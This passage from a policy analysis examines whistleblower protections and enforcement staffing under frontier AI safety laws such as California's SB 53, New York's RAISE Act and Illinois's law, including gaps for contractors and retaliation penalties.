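Regulators also depend on people inside companies to tell them what a definition misses. According to the Institute for Law & AI, California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a breach of SB 53. But only "covered employees", those who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, are protected when they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. It is unclear whether this group includes, for example, everyone who works on information security. Contractors, whom companies often hire to test models for dangers, have neither protection.

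A narrow incident definition also limits who can safely report a problem. If someone steals a model's weights but nobody is hurt, the developer can keep quiet without breaking its reporting duty, so an ordinary engineer who told the state would probably have no protection unless the company had broken some other law. Widening the definition would protect that engineer too.

Covered employees face a different obstacle, because they need reasonable cause to believe the danger results from a "catastrophic risk". The Institute for Law & AI points out that a risk of 49 deaths might fall below the act's minimum. However, the whistleblower chapter covers all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those below the compute threshold, so a covered employee could report a danger from a model for which the company owes no incident report.

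A company that retaliates faces a fine of up to $10,000, which is trivial for a large developer. The employee can also sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, but the state's general law is broader than California's and covers contractors. California's SB 53 already requires an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates for the employee, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois's channel as an advance on California.

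### Enforcement staff

Someone also has to check the reports. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves the state to rely on press reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. New York will fund a dedicated office through fees on developers, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. This spares taxpayers the cost, but the office will depend on the few companies it regulates for its budget.

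Drafters should attach a staffing estimate to every repair. If an official needs two hours to read a short notice and a week to check a full report, 200 notices and 10 full reports a year would take one person about 20 weeks. Reading the 13,008 reports from Draft A, at two hours each, would take about 14 people a full year.
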